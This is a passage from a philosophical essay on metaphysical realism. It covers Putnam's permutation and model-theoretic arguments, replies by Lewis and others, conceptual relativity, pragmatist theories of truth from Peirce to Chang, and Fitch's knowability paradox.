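|---|---|---|
| "cat" | {a} | {b} |
| "mat" | {b} | {c} |
| "on" | {(a, b)} | {(b, c)} |
| "A cat is on a mat" | True, because of a and b | True, because of b and c |
| "A mat is on a cat" | False | False |
| "Something is neither a cat nor a mat" | True, because of c | True, because of a |
| "There is exactly one cat" | True | True |

Under the shuffled interpretation, "cat" refers to the mat and "mat" refers to the teapot. "The cat is on the mat" stays true even though the mat isn't on the teapot, because "on" now refers to a relation that does hold between the mat and the teapot. Three objects have six permutations, counting the one that leaves everything in place, and here each gives a different interpretation. So the intended interpretation has five rivals, and nobody could rule out any of them by listing which sentences are true.

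In Putnam's best-known example, "cat" refers in the actual world to cherries and "mat" refers to trees. He chose the new meanings so that "A cat is on a mat" would keep its usual truth value in every possible situation. Moving the cat would therefore not make the sentence true on one interpretation and false on the other. Button explains the general method, which is to shuffle the objects of each possible world separately. The philosopher Vann McGee has objected that a proper name ought to refer to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists, and this does rule out many of the shuffled interpretations. Replacing correspondence with the looser idea that each truth has some truthmaker doesn't help, since Putnam could then shuffle the truthmakers.

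It would make little difference to truth-tracking if Putnam were right that nothing determines whether "cat" refers to cats or to cherries. Suppose a woman believes "a cat is on a mat" when there is a cat on a mat and not otherwise. Putnam's alternative interpretation leaves her sentence true in exactly the same situations. Nozick's and Roush's conditions concern only the situations in which a belief is true, not which objects its words pick out, so she tracks the truth equally well on either interpretation. But if Putnam is right, there is no fact about which things she is thinking of.

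Button emphasises that Putnam never accepted that reference is indeterminate. Putnam thought the idea absurd. He argued that metaphysical realists are committed to it, and that we should therefore reject metaphysical realism.

### Why an ideal theory could not be false

Putnam's infallibilism argument goes directly against the realist's claim that an ideal theory might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* lists its assumptions. We have a theory T that passes every observational and theoretical test. We can write T in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not". The world contains infinitely many things, as T implies, and T is consistent. The argument then runs as follows:

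1. In 1930 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent first-order theory has a *model*, an interpretation that makes all its sentences true. So T has a model.
2. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a theory of this kind that has one infinite model has models of every infinite size. So T has a model M with exactly as many objects as the world contains.
3. The objects in M may all be numbers. But since there are as many of them as there are things in the world, we can pair each one with a thing in the world and reinterpret T's words to match. Call the result W.
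4. Under W, the words of T refer to things in the world, and all of T's sentences are true. So T is true, unless W is the wrong interpretation.

Putnam then asks what could make W wrong. All of T's observation sentences and theoretical claims are true under W.

For example, the theory that unicorns graze in Wales is consistent, and it would be true if "unicorn" referred to sheep. Almost everyone will object that "unicorn" doesn't refer to sheep. The realist has to explain why that objection can still be made when the theory is ideal and covers everything.

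Accepting the argument also has a drawback. If an interpretation counted as correct just because it made T true, T would be true in almost any world. Believing T would be like counting every alarm as a fire, which gives the alarm a perfect record whatever happens in the house. So anyone who wants beliefs to depend on the facts, realist or not, needs a way to rule W out.

Some realists might try to block the argument by rejecting one of its assumptions. Button considers theories written in *second-order* logic, which allows general claims about collections of things as well as about the things themselves. If we insist that "every collection" covers every collection there is, Gödel's theorem no longer supplies the model Putnam needs. But the permutation argument works just as well in second-order logic.

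### Whether causation is "just more theory"

Most people first reply that causation fixes what words refer to. Cats cause us to say "cat", and cherries and sheep don't have the right kind of connection to the word. An interpretation that ignores these connections is wrong, even if it makes every sentence true.

Putnam answered that the realist's proposal is "just more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "A word refers to whatever is causally connected to it in the right way" to T. The shuffled interpretation makes this sentence true too, because it changes the meaning of "causally connected" and "refers" along with everything else.

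Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this misunderstands the proposal, a point he credits to Michael Devitt. The realist requires the correct interpretation to respect causation itself, rather than to make a *sentence about* causation true. Similarly, an applicant for a job that requires a driving licence can't qualify by using the words "driving licence" to mean his library card, even though this would make his sentence "I have a driving licence" true.

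Lewis thought that Putnam had refuted something, but that it wasn't realism. Suppose a detective uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed a certain set of murders. The description gives the name a reference because "murder" and the other words in it already refer to things. One might hope to explain all reference like this, by saying that our whole vocabulary refers to whatever would make our total theory true. Lewis calls this *global descriptivism*. It fails because there are then no words left over with a settled reference, and almost any world can make almost any theory true. He concludes that something other than our descriptions and intentions must also limit what we refer to. (*A Note on Global Descriptivism and Putnam’s Model-Theoretic Argument* contains the further argument that Lewis conceded too much, because even global descriptivism, reasonably understood, doesn't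 imply that an ideal theory must be true.)

Putnam thought the realist's reply begged the question because it assumes that "causation" refers to causation, which is the sort of thing Putnam had asked the realist to explain. Lewis grants that whatever account of reference the realist gives, Putnam can always ask what fixes the reference of the words in it. But the account might still be correct, and the realist might be stating it in words that refer because of the connection he is describing. Lewis concludes that a view can be true even if its defender can't win the argument, which seems right. Cats had effects on people before anyone had a theory of causation. If those effects help to fix what "cat" refers to, they do so whether or not anyone can prove it to a determined opponent.

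An example from mathematics shows why the dispute is hard to settle. In standard set theory one can prove that some infinite collections are *uncountable*, meaning too large to pair off with the whole numbers. Yet if the theory is consistent, it has a model that contains only countably many things. Lewis's side can say that "uncountable" doesn't mean uncountable in that model, so the example shows how an interpretation can make a sentence true without respecting what we mean by it. But Thoralf Skolem, who helped prove that such models exist, took this to show that notions like "uncountable" have no definite meaning. Putnam used the example in an early version of his argument.

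Michael Resnik attacked a different step. Putnam infers that if a model makes all of T's sentences true, it meets every condition we could impose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik pointed out that this inference assumes that every condition a model can meet has a matching condition we can express within T. That assumption is false, because one condition on a model is that it makes all of T's sentences true, and Tarski proved that no consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Putnam's inference is therefore invalid, but this doesn't tell us which condition the deviant models break, and a realist still has to find one.

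Sher thinks Putnam used the wrong tool. Tarski developed models to find out which sentences follow logically from which. To do that, logicians keep the meaning of logical words such as "not", "every" and "is identical to", and let the meaning of all other words vary. So "cat" can refer to something else in another model because logicians designed models that way. In the teapot example, "cat" changed its reference because it isn't a logical word, but "there is exactly one cat" stayed true because counting words are. Sher grants that the permutation argument doesn't depend on model theory, but replies that it only shows that a pattern of true and false sentences, or a set of axioms with no meaning attached, can't fix reference. On her view, a real theory of reference starts with some words that already have a meaning. We can borrow "cause" from the rest of our knowledge, use it to explain reference,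 and later revise our understanding of causes in light of what we learn.

Drew Khlentzos, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in July 2025, reports that the consensus appears to favour Lewis and Resnik, and notes that their reply, if it works, also works against the permutation argument. But Igor Douven has reconstructed Putnam's argument and defended it against the standard objections, and Barry Taylor and Button have defended the "just more theory" reply. Khlentzos calls it an open question whether these newer versions succeed.

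Button's version depends on scepticism. Metaphysical realists take seriously the possibility that an ideal theory is radically false, so they can't rule out a massive mistake by pointing to how well our theories work. Button argues that they then can't rule out that our words refer to nothing in particular. But nobody can coherently entertain this possibility, because if it were true, the words used to state it would have no definite meaning. He concludes that we should be "something vaguely in-between" metaphysical realists and Putnam's internal realists.

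### What could settle the reference of a word

Even if Lewis is right that something fixes reference, he still has to say what it is. Causation is the most popular candidate, but Button mentions two limits. Numbers don't cause anything, so causation can't explain how we refer to them. It is also notoriously hard to say which causal connections fix reference. When someone says "cat", the causes include light from the cat, events in the speaker's brain and the parents who taught the speaker the word, but the speaker isn't talking about any of those.

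Lewis preferred another answer, that some things are more *eligible* to be referred to than others because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. His example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to this object, but it takes some effort. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines eligible referents with making our theory true. The deviant interpretations are incorrect because they assign "cat" to a jumble. An ideal theory could again be false, because it might not be true when its words refer to eligible things.

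Lewis's appeal to natural classes brings back the natural relations that realists needed against Newman, whose objection Lewis names as a forerunner of Putnam's argument. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that Lewis has to hold both that classes are real and that the world divides them into arbitrary and natural ones, a view van Fraassen calls "anti-nominalism". Button says that this sounds like an article of faith, and he doubts that there are just enough elite properties to describe everything once. There might be two separate sets of properties, each sufficient for a complete description of the world.

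Button's doubt matters less for reference than for ontology. To defeat Putnam's argument, a realist only needs cats to be more eligible referents than jumbles, and they could be even if several descriptions of the world were equally good, with none better. So someone can accept Lewis's solution without believing in a single correct ontology, although they must believe that some ontologies are worse than others regardless of what anyone thinks.

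### Brains in vats

Putnam himself relied on causation in another argument, against a possibility that metaphysical realists usually accept. The possibility is that you are a brain in a vat, and a computer keeps you alive and feeds you a convincing illusion of ordinary life. Putnam argued that when such a brain uses the word "vat", the word has no causal connection to real vats. If it refers to anything, it refers to something like the images of vats that the computer produces. The brain isn't in one of those images, so its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false. Putnam inferred that the sentence is false whoever uses it, and that none of us could be a brain in a vat.

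According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam's original brain-in-a-vat argument fails. He shows at most that a brain in a vat couldn't *think* that it was one, not that there couldn't be such a brain. A man under general anaesthetic can't think that he is unconscious, but he can still be unconscious. Khlentzos adapts a stronger version from Michael McKinsey, which considers only situations in which I can follow simple reasoning, such as that if I have a body then I am not a brain in a vat. To follow that reasoning I need the concept of a brain in a vat, which a brain in a vat couldn't have, so I am not one in any of these situations. This version is valid, but it assumes that the contents of our thoughts depend on our causal surroundings, which some prominent realists, including Lewis, reject.

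Putnam's two arguments also seem to conflict. In one he relies on causal connections to settle what a brain's words refer to, and in the other he dismisses the appeal to such connections as just more theory. He could reply that only metaphysical realists cannot appeal to causation, because only they have to explain from outside language how words refer to things in the world. He thought there is nothing to explain from inside language, because "chair" refers to chairs and our use of the word already fixes this if anything does. But a realist can also say that use fixes reference, and most would add that our interactions with chairs are part of how we use the word.

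### Carnap's two kinds of question

The arguments so far concern how words refer to objects, whereas Putnam's argument from *conceptual relativity* concerns the objects themselves. Its main precursor is the work of Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist of the mid-twentieth century.

Carnap distinguished two ways of asking whether something exists. An *internal* question comes up within a language that already has rules for talking about the things in question. "Is there a table in the next room?" and "Is there a prime number above ten?" are both internal. We answer the first by looking and the second by arithmetic. Given the rules for number words, "there are numbers" is trivially true. But philosophers who ask whether numbers *really* exist are asking an *external* question, about what exists before anyone has constructed a language.

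Carnap thought that external questions have no content. At most, they can sensibly serve as proposals to adopt one language or another, which are convenient or inconvenient rather than true or false. He held that both "there is a real external world" and its denial are pseudo-statements, though people may sensibly decide to speak a language of observable things and events.

Carnap thought the claim that the world depends on us was as empty as the realist's claim that it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a realist answer, borrowed from a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. They proposed that if we can predict the value of a physical quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system in any way, something in reality corresponds to that quantity. This gives "it was there anyway" a fairly clear meaning, since nothing we did could have produced the value we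 found. We usually can't predict with certainty, but we often come close with ordinary large objects.

### Two counts of the same coins

Putnam used Ernie and Maxi's dispute to argue that what exists is relative to a scheme. Ernie counts only the three coins as objects, while Maxi counts every combination of one or more coins, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7. A pluralist in Carnap's tradition can say that three objects exist in Ernie's framework and seven in Maxi's, and that there is no further fact about how many there are.

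Peter van Inwagen rejects the claim that the two descriptions are equally good. If Ernie's description is that the bag contains three simple things *and nothing else*, it is incompatible with Maxi's. Maxi can agree that Ernie's three coins exist, since they are among her seven objects, but Ernie may deny that a pair of coins is a further object.

Khlentzos thinks there are simpler explanations of Putnam's example than making existence relative. Ernie may use "object" for ordinary objects while Maxi uses it for any combination of them, in which case they don't disagree. Or they may mean the same thing by it, and one of them is mistaken. The example can't show which explanation is right, but neither requires the coins to depend on anyone's scheme.

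Hirsch thinks Ernie and Maxi mean different things by "there is", and he generalises this into a theory called *quantifier variance*. (A *quantifier* is an expression such as "there is" or "everything".) On this theory, no meaning of "there is" is the best one, so many disputes in ontology are merely verbal. To test whether a dispute is verbal, Hirsch interprets each side charitably, by matching its sentences with the possible situations in which they would be true. Maxi says "there are seven objects in the bag" in exactly the situations where Ernie would say "there are three", so Ernie should conclude that what she says is true in her own language.

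Hirsch applies the test to harder cases. *Endurantists* think a person is wholly present at every moment of her life. *Perdurantists* think she has parts spread out in time as well as space, so that Alice on Tuesday is one part of Alice and Alice on Wednesday is another. Hirsch thinks each side should grant that the other speaks truly in its own language, even though they seem to disagree about what exists.

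Several philosophers have objected that if an endurantist grants that "Alice-on-Tuesday is a part of Alice" is true in the perdurantist's language, she seems to have granted that Alice-on-Tuesday exists, which she denies. John Hawthorne and Matti Eklund have argued that she can't even explain what the perdurantist's sentences mean, because she doesn't believe in the things their words would refer to. Khlentzos finds Jared Warren's reply to the first objection convincing, but says it is still undecided what quantifier variance implies for realism.

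If Hirsch's test works, it also explains how Ernie and Maxi can both track the contents of the bag, since their sentences are true in the same situations. But the test requires a way to match the sentences of one language with those of the other, and there may not always be one.

### Sider's best language

Sider thinks that the world has a structure of its own and that one meaning of "there is" is best, so he regards disputes about what exists as substantive. He holds that when some particles are arranged in the shape of a table, whether there is also a table is as substantive a question as whether there is life on other planets.

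Lewis's jumbled object shows the appeal of Sider's view. People who had a word for the combination of the coffee, the ink, the sparrow and the shoe, but none for sparrows, could still say true things and could even track whether the combination weighs more than a kilogram. Yet even if they said nothing false, they would seem to have missed something about the world, and the fault would seem to lie in their concepts.

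That is a reason to think that some ontologies are worse than others, but it is much weaker evidence that one of them is best. The people with the strange word have clearly done badly, but it is hard to say what either Ernie or Maxi has missed. Sider needs the world's structure to settle cases like theirs, and the defects of an absurd language give no reason to expect that it does.

### Points and regions

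Putnam also gave an example from geometry. One can describe space as made of points and treat a region as a set of points, or start with regions and treat a point as a series of regions that close in on a single place. The two theories are mathematically equivalent, so each explains everything the other does. Putnam claimed that a realist must nonetheless regard them as incompatible, because they disagree about what space is made of.

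Thomas William Barrett and Hans Halvorson deny this. They studied the similar case of points and lines, and argued that the rival theories are just convenient ways to express geometric facts that a more comprehensive theory, about both points and lines, expresses more fully. Two points determine the line through them, and two lines that cross determine the point where they meet, so someone who begins with either can still talk about the other. On this view, the two starting points lead to essentially the same theory. Khlentzos agrees, and says that the points and regions theories likewise take different things as basic but agree about what exists.

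This answer works well for geometry, because neither side has reason to deny that the other's objects exist. It doesn't settle the dispute over the coins if Ernie insists that there are no combinations. He would reject a comprehensive theory that included them, because it would be Maxi's theory. Sider could also ask whether points or regions are more fundamental, even if both exist. So Barrett and Halvorson have removed one of Putnam's best examples but not shown that there are no others.

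### An independent world without a unique description

Putnam's permutation and completeness arguments both start from a stock of objects in the world, which he shuffles or pairs with the objects of a model. He can reply that he assumes these objects only to show that realism leads to absurd results. But the absurd results also depend on the idea that nothing except our total theory fixes what we refer to, and a realist can reject that idea while still holding that the objects exist independently of us. So the arguments threaten our ability to refer to such objects, but they threaten the existence of an independent world only if nothing besides our theories could fix reference.

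If Ernie's and Maxi's descriptions are equally good, as conceptual relativity holds, there is no unique ontology, but both counts still depend on what is in the bag. Carnap's distinction likewise removes the question of which ontology is correct, but gives no reason to think that the answers to internal questions depend on us.

Putnam's internal realism conflicts with a mind-independent world, because on this view objects don't exist independently of conceptual schemes. Conceptual relativity doesn't support a claim this strong. People chose the word "star" and decided which things to apply it to, but that doesn't mean there were no stars before there were people.

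Several realists have therefore said that Putnam was wrong to treat the four claims of metaphysical realism as a package. Sankey quotes Devitt's definition of realism, on which most of the physical things that common sense and science recognise, such as stones, cats and electrons, exist objectively and independently of the mental. That definition doesn't mention a single true description. Ian Hacking argued that a realist can also do without a fixed totality of objects. He thinks that the wooden table at which he is writing and the atoms both exist independently of us, although no set of atoms is identical with the table. Alan Musgrave argues that "How many objects are on the table?" has no definite answer, unlike "How many books are on the table?", because "object" doesn't specify what to count.

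By about 1990 Putnam had given up internal realism, and he later wrote that he sympathised with critics who complained that he hadn't refuted *their* form of realism. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017), he had concluded that tying meaning and truth to verification amounts to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. From 2007 he was willing to call himself a metaphysical realist again, provided this didn't mean believing in a uniquely correct representation of the world's objects. He still thought that science allows different but equivalent descriptions, and that once we have chosen one, its truth is an objective matter.

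## The pragmatist view that truth is what inquiry would settle on

If pragmatists are right, calling a belief true means saying how it would fare in inquiry, so we can call beliefs true or false without first saying what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) lists several versions of this view: true statements might be those that are useful to believe, result from inquiry, have withstood continuing examination, or meet some standard for assertion. Putnam's internal realism, which tied truth to ideal justification, is related to pragmatism.

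Part of the pragmatist view's appeal is that one account of truth covers every subject. Misak (2026) believes that there is a desk in front of her, that arsenic will make you ill, and that women ought to be able to choose to end an early and unwanted pregnancy. She argues that the pragmatist concept of truth is enough for all three, even though getting each one right involves something different. A correspondence theorist may struggle to say which part of reality an "ought" agrees with.

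### Peirce's final opinion

Peirce (1878) begins *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* with a rule about meaning, which is that our idea of a thing is our idea of its conceivable practical effects. To call a diamond hard, for example, is to say that few other substances will scratch it.

He then applies the rule to truth, using measurements of the speed of light. One person studies the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use laboratory methods. Their results may differ at first, but as each of them improves the method, the results move towards the same value. Peirce thought all scientific research was like this. By the truth, he says, we mean "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real is whatever that opinion represents. ("Fated" only means that it is sure to happen.)

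This seems to make reality depend on opinion, which Peirce denied. He held that reality is independent of what any finite number of people think, though not of thought in general. Even if everyone accepted some arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasted, it would still be false, because another species that investigated for long enough would reach a different conclusion. So Peirce can agree with the realist that a house may be on fire when everyone believes it isn't.

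This view does not require inquiry to ever end. *Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* (2014) compares inquiry to calculating π, where each new digit brings us closer to a number we never finish writing down.

### Why most beliefs might have to be true

A traveller who doesn't speak the local language hears people use the same word whenever a goat walks past, and guesses that it means "goat". She has assumed they are mostly right about what is in front of them. If she had assumed they were mostly wrong, the word could have meant anything. Once she has settled on "goat", she can conclude that a man who uses the word for a distant sheep has made a mistake.

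Donald Davidson based an argument against scepticism on what he called the *principle of charity*, that to understand people as having beliefs at all, we have to interpret most of their beliefs as true. As Simonelli explains, Davidson thought that in the plainest cases a belief is about whatever causes it, so a belief typically caused by goats is about goats. The sceptic asks us to imagine that nearly all our beliefs are false, but on Davidson's view such states would not be beliefs about the things the sceptic has in mind.

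Davidson also imagined an omniscient interpreter, whose beliefs would all be true and who would have to find that we largely agreed with her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he came to regret this example, and his argument doesn't need it. The entry also reports that he refused to define truth in terms of anything else and rejected pragmatist theories of truth. *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* adds that Davidson nevertheless agreed with Richard Rorty, a pragmatist who drew on his work, that Davidson's position was better described as a form of pragmatism, though not Rorty's form, than as "mild correspondence".

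If the argument works, we are entitled to think that most of our beliefs are true without comparing them with the world. But it leaves room for a lot of error. Suppose someone puts a woman's brain in a vat tonight. Because her word "tree" has a history of contact with trees, she will still be thinking about trees tomorrow. She will still be right that trees have leaves, but she will be wrong about nearly everything that seems to be in front of her. Similarly, the chemists who believed in phlogiston were wrong about it but right about flames, metals and most other things, so charity doesn't guarantee that anyone's theory of what the world is made of is true.

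Davidson also thought that if we could never translate what some creatures were saying, that would be evidence that they had no language. He therefore rejected the idea of people whose way of dividing up the world we could not understand at all. This rules out the most extreme kind of pluralism, but it doesn't affect Ernie and Maxi, who can translate each other's counts of the coins.

### Chang's truth in practice

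In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), Hasok Chang develops a pragmatist theory in which a proposition is true to the extent that people can rely on it in *operationally coherent* activities. An activity is operationally coherent, roughly, when its parts work together to do what the people involved are trying to do. On this theory, truth comes in degrees and has several dimensions.

Chang says that the realities we deal with are "mind-framed" but not "mind-controlled". For example, people developed the concept of temperature, chose the scale and decided which instruments to use, but they couldn't make alcohol and mercury thermometers agree at 50 degrees by wanting them to. The world can therefore limit what we find even though we supply the concepts we use to describe it.

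Chang compares his view to Putnam's internal realism, but he understands realism as a commitment to learn as much as we can about realities. Most philosophers understand it as the claim that science states the truth about the world. He is also a pluralist who thinks two systems of practice can each contain truths even if they have no common measure. A pragmatist might say the same of two neural networks that use different concepts for the same task.

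Realists will find some consequences of the definition hard to accept. Chemists smelted ore successfully while relying on phlogiston theory, so under the definition "burning things give off phlogiston" seems to be true to some extent. Chang can reply that the claim supported fewer coherent activities than its successor did. A realist will say that the phlogiston claim is simply false, and that the chemists succeeded because other things they believed were true.

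Dewulf (2026) argues in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence* that the notion of operational coherence is ambiguous. Another worry is that an activity might be coherent and fail, or incoherent and succeed, in which case coherence is a poor guide for scientists. One way to repair this is to require systematic success as well. This seems sensible, but truth's connection to the world would then depend on success rather than coherence.

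Marques (2026) takes a related position in *Practice-Constituted Realism*. He treats scientific theories as formal structures and argues that scientific practice determines the conditions under which they are true.

### Worley's case against the territory

G Gordon Worley makes a more radical proposal in *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, a post on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's comparison of beliefs to maps is popular. Worley argues that if a belief is true when it matches the territory, we have to assume that a territory exists before we have any way of telling what is true. The existence of an external world is then a metaphysical assumption, and Worley holds that we should avoid assumptions we don't need. Worley proposes that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts what we experience. We can then keep the metaphor, with predictions as the map and experience as the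 territory.

A commenter replied with an example from the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Patterns on a large enough grid can work as computers, so some of them might be intelligent. At every step, a list of N² ones and zeros completely describes a grid with N squares on each side. A creature living on the grid could never write down the list, but it could believe that the list existed and discover rules that the entries obey. The commenter concluded that a God's-eye view makes perfect sense, even though nobody inside the world can have one.

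Worley answers that the creature has only inferred the list from inside its world, and that building on such an inference adds a risk of error. That is true, but a belief can be uncertain without being meaningless, and the commenter says he isn't completely certain that 7 is prime either.

Worley's argument has the same weak step as the comparison argument, since realists can use predictions to test for truth while denying that truth consists in predicting well. The difference between testing for truth and defining it becomes clear with beliefs that predict nothing.

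### Truths that nobody could discover

Suppose we have agreed on exactly which animals count as dinosaurs. The number of dinosaurs that ever lived was either odd or even, but it is very unlikely that enough evidence survives for anyone to work out which. If truth is what inquiry would settle on, then neither "the number was odd" nor "the number was even" is true. Yet inquiry does settle that it was one or the other, since every whole number is. The pragmatist seems forced to say that "the number was odd or even" is true although neither of the two options is true.

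According to Millgram (2024), lost details of the distant past were a major problem for the early pragmatists, and Putnam and Hartry Field later repeated almost the same argument.

Peirce raised the difficulty himself, asking about lost books and gems at the bottom of the ocean. He replied that, for any meaningful question, we can't rule out that a long enough investigation would answer it. A few years earlier, he noted, few people would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. This is a useful warning against declaring things unknowable. But astronomers still had starlight to study, whereas most dinosaurs left no remains. For Peirce to be right about every such question, the evidence would always have to survive somewhere, and a theory of truth shouldn't depend on that.

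Some of Peirce's defenders therefore weaken the claim. Andrew Howat treats the idea that inquiry would reach all truths as a *hinge proposition*, something people take for granted in order to inquire at all, and doesn't use it to define truth. *Of Hopes and Hinges* (2024) discusses Howat's proposal and defends the idea as a reasonable hope. We can hope to answer a question without being sure that its answer can be discovered. But the weakened claim no longer gives Peirce a definition of truth to replace the realist's. Even if we never find out about the dinosaurs, their number was still odd or even, and something other than inquiry made it so.

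A pragmatist could also appeal to an inquiry that nobody carried out. If someone had been there to count every dinosaur, they would have reached an odd number or an even one, and that is what it means for the number to be odd or even. It is hard to see what could explain the result of this imaginary count except the number of dinosaurs. Peirce had also made this reply difficult for himself. He imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and he held that whether it would have resisted scratching is a question about how to arrange our language, not a question of fact. If so, it is equally not a question of fact what inquiry would have found if someone had conducted it. (Nozick's definition of tracking would be in trouble as well, since it is entirely about what would have happened.)

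Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, proposes a modified account that still ties truth to evidence but allows for some truths that people can't recognise. Such an account can allow for truths about dinosaurs that no one can discover. But the more truths of this kind it allows, the less a realist will disagree with it.

### Fitch's proof that some truths are unknowable

Inquiry cannot reach one kind of truth, for purely logical reasons. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that if every truth *can* be known, then every truth *is* known. The argument came from an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives each step. Here Kp means "someone at some time knows that p", and ◇ means "it is possible that".

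1. Assume that every truth can be known. That is, for every p, if p then ◇Kp.
2. Assume also that there is a truth that nobody ever knows. Then for some p, p and not Kp.
3. The whole of "p and not Kp" is a truth, so by step 1 it can be known: ◇K(p and not Kp).
4. Suppose that someone did know it: K(p and not Kp).
5. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, so Kp and K(not Kp).
6. Nobody can know a falsehood, so K(not Kp) gives us not Kp. We now have both Kp and not Kp, which is a contradiction.
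7. So nobody knows "p and not Kp". Since steps 4 to 6 used only logic and general principles about knowledge, nobody *could* know it: not ◇K(p and not Kp).
8. This contradicts step 3. If every truth can be known, there is therefore no truth that nobody ever knows.
9. So for every p, if p then Kp. Every truth is known.

For example, suppose that the number of dinosaurs was odd and that nobody ever knows this. Nobody could discover both facts, because anyone who discovered that the number was odd would make it false that nobody ever knows it.

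Almost everyone thinks there are unknown truths, so a pragmatist who accepts the proof has to restrict step 1. Neil Tennant limits it to *Cartesian* statements, those that someone could know without contradiction. Michael Dummett limits it to basic statements and explains the truth of complex statements in terms of the basic ones. Both restrictions block step 3. Critics complain that the only reason to adopt either restriction is to avoid the proof. Tennant answers that realists and their opponents were never really arguing about sentences like "p and nobody knows it", and that the interesting question is whether any other truths are unknowable.

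Timothy Williamson tried to show that Tennant's restriction isn't enough. Suppose there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it. Then this sentence is true: "There is pottery there, and if anyone ever knows that there is, the number of books now on Williamson's desk is even." The part after "and" is true only because nobody ever knows about the pottery. The same sentence with "odd" in place of "even" is also true. If someone could know the first sentence, that number could be even, and if someone could know the second, it could be odd. But if that number is 13, it can't be even in any possible situation. Tennant replies that "13 is even" is itself a contradiction, so his restriction already excludes one of the two sentences.

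Other responses leave step 1 unrestricted, or nearly so. Williamson pointed out that *intuitionistic* logic, which doesn't let us infer p from "not not p", permits the proof up to step 8 but not step 9. A pragmatist who adopts this logic can therefore deny that every truth is known. But she must accept that if nobody ever knows that there is pottery at the spot, then there is none, and this looks plainly false. Dummett came to accept such consequences.

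Dorothy Edgington distinguishes the situation someone knows about from the situation in which they know it. Nobody in our situation can know that p is true and forever unknown here, but someone in another possible situation might know this about ours. Williamson asks how a merely possible person, with no causal connection to our world, could think about our world in particular. Edgington replies that the two situations can share the relevant history up to some point.

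Dabay applies the proof directly to Peirce's theory and argues that the theory can survive if inquiry is infinite. This fits the comparison with π, since an opinion that inquiry approaches but never reaches may be one that nobody ever knows.

There is no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong. It seems to refute the unqualified claim that every truth can be known, but a pragmatist can accept exceptions that concern our own ignorance. The dinosaur example is a more serious problem, because whether the number of dinosaurs was odd has nothing to do with what anybody knows.

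### What makes a procedure good

In April 2026 another writer on LessWrong proposed that "truth tracking" only means having good epistemic procedures. The writer argues that we have no access to the truth itself, so we can only check the quality of the map by asking who made it, when they last updated it and how it compares with other maps. On this proposal, knowledge is justified belief and doesn't have to be true.

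In the writer's example, a guide called Chris takes a group across a frozen lake. It has been below freezing for weeks, Chris has already crossed several times this year, and the ice has a flaw that nobody could reasonably have detected. The group crosses safely, but on the way back the ice cracks and someone falls in. The writer compares this with a second lake that has no flaw, where Chris has made the same checks and has the same reasons for thinking the ice is safe. The writer thinks it would be odd to say that Chris knows the ice is safe at the second lake but not at the first, since the difference between the lakes plays no part in his reasoning.

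We can't fairly blame Chris, but the example also shows why tracking is more than having good reasons. His checks would have come out the same whether or not the ice had the flaw, so his belief did not depend on whether the ice was safe in that respect. A radar survey that revealed hidden flaws would be a better procedure because its results would depend on whether the ice had such flaws.

The same is true of maps. We prefer a recent map because roads change and an old map is more likely to be wrong about them. If maps had nothing to match, there would be no reason to care about the date. "Good procedure" therefore seems to mean "procedure that tends to lead to truth", and pragmatists can't use it to explain truth without going in a circle. (The April writer doesn't deny that truth matters, and says that it eliminates bad hypotheses in the long run.)

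Peirce tried to rank methods of settling opinion without assuming which opinions are true. In an early manuscript, he argues that clinging to opinions leads to persecution, which gives way to public opinion, and that none of the three produces lasting agreement. Investigation differs because its final conclusion doesn't depend on what the investigators believed at the start.

A method can give everyone the same verdict, whatever they believed before, without tracking the truth, as a smoke alarm that is stuck on does. But people who compare the alarm with other methods, such as looking for flames, will soon find that the results disagree. This is why the different ways of measuring the speed of light matter so much to Peirce. He explains their agreement by saying that investigation carries people to one conclusion "by a force outside of themselves". A realist would say much the same, and would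 add that the force is the speed of light acting on the instruments.

A pragmatist can therefore judge procedures by whether they lead to successful predictions, give us control over events, and produce beliefs that survive criticism. The stuck alarm fails these tests because people run downstairs and find no fire. A realist will object that "there is no fire" has to be true for this to count against the alarm. The pragmatist can agree, and add that we accept ordinary beliefs like this one until someone has a reason to question them. We can test an alarm without first justifying all our beliefs.

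This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because realists test their methods in the same way. But the answer works only if the world partly determines which predictions succeed. Peirce and Chang both accept that it does, so they need something independent of inquiry, even if it isn't a ready-made ontology.

### Whether the disagreement matters in practice

Realists and pragmatists can usually draw the same conclusions from the same experiments, but they disagree about cases that no experiment could settle. Button gives the example of a world that came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Metaphysical realists think even an ideal theory could be wrong in this way. For Peirce, the five-minute story can't be true if no investigation could ever count in favour of it.

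This disagreement wouldn't change how anyone digs up fossils, but the dispute over pluralism could have practical effects. Suppose two groups of scientists use different concepts, and each can do things the other can't. Someone who thinks only one ontology is correct has some reason to ask which group is right and to drop the other's concepts. Chang's commitment to learning as much as possible is a reason to keep both groups working. A realist might also keep both working, in case the leading group is the wrong one.

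## Does success at predicting and acting require a correct world model?

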